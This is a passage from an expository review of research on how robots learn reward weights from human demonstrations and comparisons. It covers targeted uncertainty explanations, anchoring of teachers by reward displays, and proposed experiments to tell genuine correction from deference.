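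To decide what to say, the robot compares all 16 sets of features that the teacher might have neglected, multiplying the four probabilities for each set. If all the sets start out equally plausible, there is a 68 per cent probability that the teacher neglected only the laptop and a 28 per cent probability that they neglected both the laptop and the height. The robot chooses the most probable set, tells the teacher that it is uncertain about distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

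### Two sets of demonstrations

A teacher who concentrates on the laptop may let the mug tilt. An ordinary learning algorithm would respond to the tilt by lowering its estimate of how much uprightness matters. It would also keep treating the uneven laptop distances in the first crossings as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter.

Merker and colleagues avoid both errors by setting each feature's β, the teacher's reliability on that feature, separately for the two sets of demonstrations. The laptop gets a low β in the first set and a high one in the new set, while the other three features get the reverse. The robot therefore learns about the laptop mainly from the new demonstrations, in which it asked the teacher to think about the laptop, and about the other features mainly from the first set.

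In simulation, this method recovered the reward faster than asking about features chosen at random. The simulated teacher gave ten flawed demonstrations and then up to five targeted ones. It attended perfectly to every feature the robot named, which real teachers may not do. Ignoring some features also did less harm than ignoring others. When the simulated teacher ignored height, the robot's reward was already good, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to stay low anyway.

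### Twelve people and a real arm

The user study tested whether people would respond usefully to the explanation. Twelve participants guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. At the start and again before each condition, the experimenters told them all four goals: hold the mug level, carry it low over the table, and keep it well clear of both the laptop and any people.

Every participant taught under three conditions, in an order that varied by person. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried out the crossing it currently rated best, so that people could see what was wrong. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had been badly taught about the person and three for one that had been badly taught about the laptop, for a total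 of 216 demonstrations.

The researchers combined each person's demonstrations with a fixed set of flawed ones and measured the change in reward recovery as a fraction of the range of true rewards in the test set. Recovery rose by 0.021 with an explanation. It fell by 0.018 in the unguided condition and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. The explanation condition was significantly better than both (p < 0.001), but the gain was about 2 per cent of the range.

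Watching the robot helped no more than getting no guidance. After seeing the robot's crossing, participants often misjudged which feature was at fault, but nearly all of them reported emphasising the right one after hearing the feature's name. This fits the earlier point that many different weights can produce the same path.

### Was it the explanation or the weighting?

The main comparison gave the explanation condition an extra advantage. The software used the separate β values only in that condition, because it was the only one in which the robot had told people what to attend to. When Merker and colleagues analysed the same explained demonstrations without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017, almost exactly as it did in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the explanation condition was still slightly ahead, but the differences were no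 longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

The weighting therefore accounted for much of the effect. A robot that treats its laptop weight as unreliable can apparently learn something about the laptop from almost any new crossing, as long as it doesn't also revise what it has learned about the mug's angle. Merker and colleagues reply that the robot shouldn't assume people attended to the laptop unless it asked them to. That is a fair point, and it means the explanation can also make the teacher's next demonstrations easier to interpret.

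The study may also understate how much the explanation helps the teacher, because participants in the unguided condition had just heard that the robot should avoid laptops. Someone who had forgotten about the laptop would have more to gain from a reminder.

The demonstrations did change, though not entirely as intended. The table shows how far people kept the arm from the object the robot had been badly taught about. The spread is the standard deviation between participants.

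| Badly taught feature | Measure | Unguided | After watching | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to person | average | 0.412 | 0.393 | 0.418 |
| | spread | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Distance to laptop | average | 0.378 | 0.360 | 0.380 |
| | spread | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.137 |

The averages hardly changed, but people differed from each other much more after an explanation. Merker and colleagues attribute this to the wording. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and brought the arm closer than they otherwise would have. Others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. Because the explanation left out the weight, people had to guess which way the robot was wrong. Showing the laptop's weight as 0.0 might have resolved this, although nobody has tested it.

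### The workload result

Merker and colleagues expected explanations to reduce workload because people would have less to think about. The average NASA-TLX scores were 25.6 with an explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot. The differences were not significant overall (p = 0.480) or on any of the six items. Demonstrations took about 15 to 17 seconds in every condition.

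One likely reason is that people moved the same arm along much the same path the same number of times, whatever the robot had told them. A difference of 2.5 points is also too small for a study of 12 people to detect reliably. There could still be a modest benefit, but the result doesn't support the claim that naming the feature makes demonstrations easier.

Participants were split on this too, with five preferring the explanation, five preferring to watch the robot, and two preferring no guidance. Those who liked watching said it gave them a concrete way to fix the problem. One person who preferred no guidance said that knowing exactly what had confused the robot meant they had to "think a bit more" about how to fix it.

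### Asking questions instead

If a teacher struggled to demonstrate a feature, asking them to try again may not be the best remedy. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues had the robot ask people to choose between two trajectories instead. The robot still finds badly taught features the same way, but now uses the result to correct its belief before asking any questions.

For the mug robot, that means keeping what it learned from the demonstrations about uprightness, the person and the height, and erasing what it learned about the laptop. It also sets the weights of irrelevant objects, such as the apple, close to zero. The robot is then most uncertain about the laptop, so the most informative question is usually a pair of crossings at different distances from it. Without this correction, the robot would start by assuming that the laptop hardly matters and use its first few questions to correct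 this.

In simulation, the corrected starting belief improved the reward by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions.

The user study had four conditions: with and without this correction, and with and without an explanation. Twelve new participants each answered 80 questions, ten for each of two tasks in every condition. In the conditions with an explanation, participants were told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop or to the person, and were asked to focus on that feature when comparing the trajectories.

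Both the corrected belief (F(1,11) = 126.68) and the explanation (F(1,11) = 71.92) improved reward recovery (p < 0.001 for both). The F statistic compares the variation due to a condition with the remaining variation, and is usually close to 1 when the condition has no effect. The two changes helped about equally when used alone, and using them together helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

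These values are very large for 12 people, partly because the design left little room for people to differ. Everyone answered on behalf of the same four goals, and every session began with the same flawed demonstrations, which the researchers had simulated once and reused. The results could also depend on that particular set of demonstrations.

As in the May study, the explanation changed what the robot did as well as what people heard. The robot treats an answer given after an explanation as if it depended only on the named feature, and chooses its questions accordingly. The October study doesn't report what happens when people hear the explanation but the robot interprets their answers in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from better interpretation.

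### Why workload fell this time

| Condition | Average workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 24.7 |
| Corrected belief only | 25.1 |
| Explanation only | 17.6 |
| Both | 17.2 |

The explanation lowered workload by seven or eight points (F(1,11) = 16.37, p = 0.002), while the corrected belief made no difference. People also found the questions easier to answer when they knew what to look for (p = 0.002), but they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113).

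Explanations may lower workload by replacing other work, which would explain the contrast with the May study. Someone comparing two crossings without an explanation has to weigh the mug's angle, its height and two distances against each other. With the explanation, they only have to see which crossing stays farther from the laptop. Guiding an arm by hand takes effort that no explanation can remove. Overall workload was lower for explained questions (17.4) than for the explained demonstrations in May (24.2), but these were separate groups of people and the difference was not significant (p = 0.205).

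However, some of the work that people avoided would have been useful, because the robot also has to learn how to weigh the laptop against the person.

### Too much attention to one feature

In the October simulations, when only one feature had been badly taught, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the robot's reward got worse. The robot kept learning about the named feature from the answers, but learned nothing about how to balance that feature against the others.

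If the mug robot's teacher attends only to the laptop, for example, every answer favours the crossing that stays farther from it. A larger laptop weight always makes such answers more probable, so the robot can't learn from them when to stop increasing it. The method also keeps the sum of the squared weights at or below 1, so the other weights have to shrink once the laptop weight accounts for most of that total.

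Suppose the laptop weight rises to 0.8, although the teacher intended 0.3. To keep their proportions, the other weights must then shrink by about a quarter, to 0.45 for uprightness, 0.37 for the person and −0.15 for height. The table gives the values of the three halfway routes before and after this change.

| Route | Before the questions | After too many questions about the laptop | Under the teacher's weights |
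|---|---|---|---|
| Over the keyboard | 8.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Middle | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Close to the person | 5.9 | 11.6 | 8.6 |

The robot at first prefers to carry the coffee over the keyboard, but by the end it prefers to carry it right beside the person. At some point in between, it would have chosen the middle route the teacher wanted.

Participants in the user study noticed a similar difficulty. One was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the other factors, and another liked balancing them. The rewards the robot learned from participants were still better with explanations after ten questions. Ten questions may have been too few for the decline to appear. Participants may also have kept the other goals in mind when the robot asked them to focus on one, whereas the simulated teacher ignored everything else.

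Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot becomes more certain, so that later questions cover the other features again. They haven't tested this with people, and they warn that changing the instructions partway through could make the questions harder to understand. A simpler safeguard might be to show the teacher the current weights from time to time. A teacher who sees 0.8 for the laptop and 0.37 for the person has good reason to stop answering questions about the laptop.

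### Messages aimed at the teacher's mistakes

A message about the robot's uncertainty is the same for every teacher, but teachers differ in what they already know about the robot. This matters most when several people share the teaching. Someone who taught the robot on Monday won't know what another person taught it on Thursday, and may repeat the same lesson.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, built a robot that tracks what each teacher has seen. It uses this to estimate what the teacher thinks the robot knows, and picks the message that corrects the largest error in that belief. Each message is a pair of examples with the preferred one marked. A simpler version uses a pair that summarises the robot's own average belief, regardless of who is teaching.

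In simulations with four teachers taking turns, the number of teaching rounds grew in proportion to the number of reward weights. With 20 weights, the robot needed about 22 rounds without messages, 19 with tailored messages, and 16 when every teacher knew exactly what the robot had learned. General summaries helped with 10 weights, but with 20 or more they were no better than no messages. This is some evidence that general summaries become less useful as a reward gets more complex, though only for simulated teachers.

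The experiment with people was much larger than either of the mug studies. The 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, which required it to learn a reward with nine weights. They took turns teaching with a simulated partner whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final reward was closest to the true one with tailored messages, but the advantage was small, at 0.30 standard deviations over no messages and 0.24 over summaries.

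Those final scores include the partner's teaching. In their own rounds, participants improved the robot's behaviour more with tailored messages than with none (p = 0.038), but not significantly more than with summaries (p = 0.476). Tailoring the message therefore added little to what participants taught the robot. They also rated mental demand after each condition, but the published results cover only the robot's learning.

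A related experiment had more favourable results. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a learner by placing cards, and the learner's feedback addressed their mistaken beliefs about what it knew. This feedback led them to teach more informatively, and they tended to finish in fewer moves. They rated it the most useful kind of feedback, but were no more confident in their teaching.

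### Errors the robot doesn't notice

A targeted explanation can name only the problems that the robot detects. Merker and colleagues' variance rule detects inconsistent teaching, but a robot can also learn the wrong weight from consistent teaching. If the laptop stood at the far edge of the table during every demonstration, its distance from the mug would hardly vary. The rule would then probably classify the laptop as well taught, even though no demonstration had included a crossing.

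The two kinds of explanation would help with different errors.

| What has gone wrong | Targeted explanation | Full list of weights |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher neglected the laptop and its weight is 0.0 | names the laptop | shows 0.0 |
| The laptop was always out of the way and its weight is 0.0 | probably leaves it out | shows 0.0 |
| The teacher always made a wide detour around the person because of a cable on the floor, so that weight is too high | leaves it out | shows the high weight |
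| The laptop weight happens to be right, but the robot has little evidence for it | names the laptop | shows 0.3, with no sign of doubt |

The last row describes a weakness of the full list, which can give the complete reward and still leave out how sure the robot is of each number. A display could add that information, but the teacher would have more to read.

The language-model filter can also hide uncertainty that matters to a particular teacher, because it is based on what a typical person would care about. A teacher who wants the mug kept away from a certain bowl would never hear that the robot was unsure about the bowl. Merker and colleagues propose having the robot first ask people whether a feature matters to them.

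The robot can also make the opposite mistake and name a feature that the teacher had taught well. In the October simulations, this made the robot discard a good weight, and it then needed several answers to recover. Participants never faced this problem, because the researchers supplied the correct feature in both studies. The experiments therefore don't show how people would respond to a wrong message, or how often a real teacher's demonstrations would produce one.

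The studies also gave people their goals, reminded them of those goals, and used only four features. Four weights are few enough to display in full, so a one-line message could save little reading. Neither study compared the message with the complete list. A fair test would use a reward with more features, perhaps twelve, and let people teach until they were satisfied. It would also include some robot errors that the variance rule would miss. One group would see a targeted message, another would see all the weights, and a third would see all the weights with the uncertain ones marked. The researchers could then compare the final reward and the total time spent teaching.

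## Can a reward explanation bias the teacher?

A display that shows the mug robot's laptop weight as 0.0 helps only if the teacher recognises the number as a mistake. A teacher who has never thought about how much the laptop matters might accept 0.0 as reasonable and teach accordingly. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the pull towards a number or answer a person has already seen. An anchored teacher could get full marks on a test of reward understanding, because they know the robot's reward and now share it, while the robot learns nothing about its error.

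The robot can't distinguish an anchored answer from a sincere one. Suppose it considers laptop weights of 0.0 and 0.3 equally likely, and asks the teacher five times to choose between the keyboard route and the middle route. Under the paired-comparison formula with β set to 1, a teacher who cares about the laptop (weight 0.3) picks the middle route 71 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't (weight 0.0) picks it 43 per cent of the time. If the teacher chose the middle route all five times, the robot would assign a probability of 93 per cent to the 0.3 weight. If the teacher followed the display and chose the keyboard route all five times, the robot would assign 97 per cent to the 0.0 weight, because it would have counted its own earlier estimate as new evidence from the teacher.

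### Anchoring among people who label data

Evidence that an explanation can bias a teacher comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), 36 people trained a classifier to predict whether a person in a census database earned more than $80,000 a year. They labelled the cases for which the classifier's predictions were least certain. Twelve participants saw only the person's details, such as age, education and occupation. Another 12 also saw the classifier's prediction, and the remaining 12 saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. Everyone labelled 20 cases for a classifier that had barely started learning and 20 for one that had already learned from 200 labels.

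Each bar's length was the feature's value multiplied by its weight in the classifier. Each term wᵢφᵢ in the mug robot's reward is calculated the same way, so the chart resembled a reward decomposition for a single state.

The effect of the chart depended on how much people knew about incomes, which the researchers judged from 20 practice cases. Among people who had done well in practice, labels were more accurate with the chart and prediction together than with the prediction alone, while among those who had done badly they were less accurate (p = 0.03 for the difference between these effects). The people who had done badly also agreed with more of the classifier's wrong predictions when they saw the chart (p = 0.05). Ghai and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. The chart seems to have made wrong predictions more convincing to people who couldn't easily spot the flaws in the reasons it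 showed.

The classifiers learned about equally well in all three groups. In the early stage, accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points with no prediction on the screen, 11.7 with predictions and 11.8 with charts. Anchoring therefore did no measurable harm over 20 labels, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

The chart raised workload compared with labelling from the details alone, but only for people who already knew something about AI (p = 0.04). The researchers suggest that these people examined the explanations more carefully. If so, an explanation that adds no workload isn't always a success, because people may be accepting predictions without checking the bars. However, only 11 of the 36 participants had no knowledge of AI, or about four per group.

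The same charts also prompted useful criticism. People who saw only predictions mostly commented on the person's job, whereas people who saw charts objected to a wider range of features. The chart group made 81 comments about particular weights, such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less", and typically mentioned one feature at a time. They rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones. Unlike the other groups, they also trusted the early classifier less and the later one more.

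The results may not carry over to rewards, because the census task has a right answer that doesn't depend on the person labelling. Someone who knows little about incomes may do well to defer to a good classifier. The mug robot's teacher is the authority on how much the laptop matters, and so gains nothing by deferring to the robot. People should also know their own wishes better than they know strangers' incomes, so they should anchor less. But few teachers could say whether the laptop deserves 0.2 or 0.3, and they may accept whatever precise number they see on a screen.

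As a remedy, Ghai and colleagues propose either asking for the person's own judgement before showing the explanation or showing a partial explanation that doesn't reveal the model's judgement. A targeted explanation similarly names the laptop without giving a weight that the teacher might drift towards. However, the researchers advise against showing fewer than the five features they used, because people criticise features they see more readily than they recall missing ones.

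### A score beside each path

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to influence teachers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, includes the paired comparisons that taught the mug robot. The formula behind those comparisons is a *preference model*, which assumes that people compare the total reward along each path. Another model assumes that they compare regret, meaning how far each path's decisions fall short of the best available.

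The two models can disagree about short clips. In the researchers' delivery game, a vehicle earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each move, but collecting a coin cancels that loss. A vehicle that makes three moves towards a distant destination scores −3, while one that moves away from its destination and collects three coins scores 0. The second vehicle does better by total reward, but the first does better by regret.

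Instead of looking for the formula that best describes people, the researchers tried to make people fit a chosen formula. They ran three experiments, each with a control group:

- They displayed each path's total reward or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. The groups had 39, 43 and 42 people.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, with 10 people per group.
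- They changed only the question, with 9 people per group. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

A follow-up to the training experiment taught people in the delivery game and then collected their choices in a different game about a spaceship.

| Change | Target | Did choices move towards the target? | Was the learned reward better? |
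|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | total reward | yes | yes |
| | regret | yes | yes |
| Training | total reward | yes | no |
| | regret | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new game | total reward | yes | yes |
| | regret | no | yes |
| New question | total reward | slightly | yes |
| | regret | not significantly | yes |

The effects on choices are significant at p < 0.01 for the scores and wherever training worked, and at p < 0.05 for the question about immediate outcomes. These tests compare individual choices, and each person made up to 50, so the results look more certain than groups of nine or ten people can justify. The last column reflects how often the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour, which the researchers judged from graphs.

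The on-screen score is close to a direct reward display because it shows people numbers from the reward function while they teach. It is easier to follow than a list of weights but harder to criticise. A teacher who sees 8.2 beside the keyboard route and 7.9 beside the middle route knows which one the robot prefers, but can't see that the laptop contributes nothing to either number.

People in the experiment were right to follow the score, because the researchers calculated it from the true reward. They describe this version as a proof of concept, since nobody has the true reward when teaching a real robot. A robot that is still learning could only show scores calculated from the reward it has learned so far. If people followed those scores as readily, their choices would reinforce the robot's errors.

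Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't show whether a display would do that for a teacher with personal preferences, because participants learned from the instructions what every coin and road surface was worth. In these experiments, conformity meant that a formula using those values predicted people's choices. A mug robot's teacher has their own values, and could conform perfectly to the robot's formula while choosing by the robot's weights instead of their own.

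The table also shows that choices closer to the formula don't always teach the robot better. Training people to use total reward brought their choices closer to the formula, but the robot learned a worse reward from them than from the control group. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what total-reward choices can reveal about the underlying reward. In the new game, training in regret didn't bring choices closer to the formula, yet the learned reward improved. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game tired people out. Those participants reported more trouble focusing and following the method than those trained in total reward. Untrained people's choices also fit the regret formula better than trained people's choices fit the total-reward formula, so training in total reward taught people a less natural way of choosing.

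A small change in wording can have an unintended effect. In another follow-up, with 10 people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where each path would leave the vehicle. People did not shift significantly towards choosing that way, but they did shift significantly towards regret (p < 0.05). Designers who ask teachers to focus on a feature should therefore check how the request changes the teachers' answers.

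### Asking the teacher to approve the reward

A robot can reduce the risk of passive acceptance by asking the teacher to judge its explanation. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), the robot explains its reward in a particular state and a tester approves or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the robot explains another reward that fits its training data, and the tester picks the explanation with the better reasoning.

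The researchers illustrate this with a self-driving car that has learned from trips on which dogs always appeared with their owners. Stopping for pedestrians, stopping only for pedestrians with dogs, and stopping for either pedestrians or dogs would all fit those trips. A later paper by the same researchers, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), gives example numbers for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The car's explanation attributes 0.25 of its decision to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the combination and 0.1 to objects in general. From the low figure for dogs, the tester can see that the car might not stop for a dog on its own, even though no such scene has occurred.

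One explanation the researchers tried is the gradient, which measures how much the reward changes when a feature changes slightly. For a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of weights, so the tester is in effect judging a full reward display. A tester who could write out the correct list would remove all doubt about the reward at once. Choosing between two explanations is easier. If the pairs are random, each choice halves the set of possible rewards on average, so about seven choices would remove 99 per cent of them. The researchers warn that real pairs may not be random, and they used 64 choices in their experiments with rewards of this kind. At 20 seconds each, that would take a person more than 20 minutes.

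The method greatly improved the learned rewards in most tests. In the dog example, a car that learned only from trips scored −4.19 on average in new situations. With feedback on gradients, it scored −2.01, almost the best possible score of −2.00. With saliency maps, it scored −15.6. The maps can show a tester that dogs matter, but not whether the reward favours avoiding or hitting them, so approving this incomplete explanation was worse than having no explanation.

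All these scores come from simulations in five small domains. Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants, and their proofs assume the feedback is always correct. The later paper leaves guarantees for less accurate testers to future work. *Tell me why* (2024) adds that the method works only where people can understand the features.

The method assumes that the teacher's feedback is correct. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the method treats an approved explanation as exactly right and gives zero probability to every reward that would produce a different one. Suppose the mug robot's teacher glances at weights of 0.6, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.2 and approves them. The robot then rules out the intended laptop weight of 0.3, and no later answer can restore it. The anchored teacher who chose the keyboard route five times had left the robot 3 per cent unsure, so further teaching could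 still have corrected the mistake. It would be safer to treat approval as strong evidence that might be wrong, particularly when the teacher approves quickly.

### Judging whether feedback helped

Teachers may also be biased towards their own teaching. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 people corrected the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the software picked the ready-made policy that best matched the corrections so far. Everyone outside the control group could reject the update and knew it could make the agent worse.

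In the control group, where the software adopted every update automatically, about 65 per cent of updates improved the agent's average score across 18 layouts. Accepting every update would have been a fairly good strategy, so harmful updates are the better test of judgement. People who watched both policies in the layout they had just corrected judged only 42.0 per cent of harmful updates correctly. Those who watched them in a layout chosen to show how the policies differed judged 72.7 per cent correctly (p = 0.0002).

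The researchers attribute the low figure to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. Some of these people may instead have accurately judged what they saw, because an update can improve the agent in the layout a person has corrected and make it worse elsewhere. The mug robot's teacher could make the same mistake after watching the robot avoid the laptop in one position.

People who watched the familiar layout also agreed more strongly that the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55 out of 7, p = 0.042). They may have been right, but this didn't help them decide whether the change was good overall.

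The researchers picked the layout where the two policies' scores differed most under the true reward. A real robot would have trouble doing this because it has only its learned reward, which could lead it to skip the most revealing scene, as with HIGHLIGHTS. It could instead look for layouts where the two policies move most differently and let the teacher judge which policy is better.

### How to tell correction from deference

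None of these studies shows whether people who see a robot's mistaken reward weights correct them or adopt them. An experiment could find out by estimating each teacher's own weights from a set of choices before they see anything about the robot. The display would then show some teachers a laptop weight that is too low and others one that is too high, at random. Afterwards, everyone would make a similar set of choices, and the researchers would calculate

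pull = (weight after − weight before) / (weight shown − weight before)

A pull of 0 means that the display had no effect, and 1 means that the teacher adopted the displayed number. If a teacher's choices imply a laptop weight of 0.3 before a display of 0.0 and 0.2 after it, the pull is a third. Some teachers might change their minds for good reasons after thinking harder about the laptop, but a randomly chosen number gives them no reason to move towards it, so an average pull above 0 would indicate deference. A group that sees no display would show how much teachers' choices vary without one.

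A negative pull could mean two things. A teacher who sees a weight of 0.0 and then chooses as if it were 0.5 may be exaggerating to correct the robot, or may have come to care more about the laptop. The researchers could distinguish these by asking for two sets of choices, one that teaches the robot and one, with learning switched off, that only records which crossing the person would want.

The experiment should also include displays with no errors, because without them a teacher who rejects every display would look like a perfect judge. Each teacher's score could be the share of wrong displays they reject minus the share of correct ones they reject. A perfect judge would score 1, and a teacher who accepts or rejects every display would score 0. Tests of reward understanding would show whether teachers who accepted a wrong display had read it properly. Response times and workload ratings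 would also help, since a quick, effortless acceptance suggests that the teacher didn't check the weights, while a slow, demanding one suggests that they checked and were persuaded by the display.
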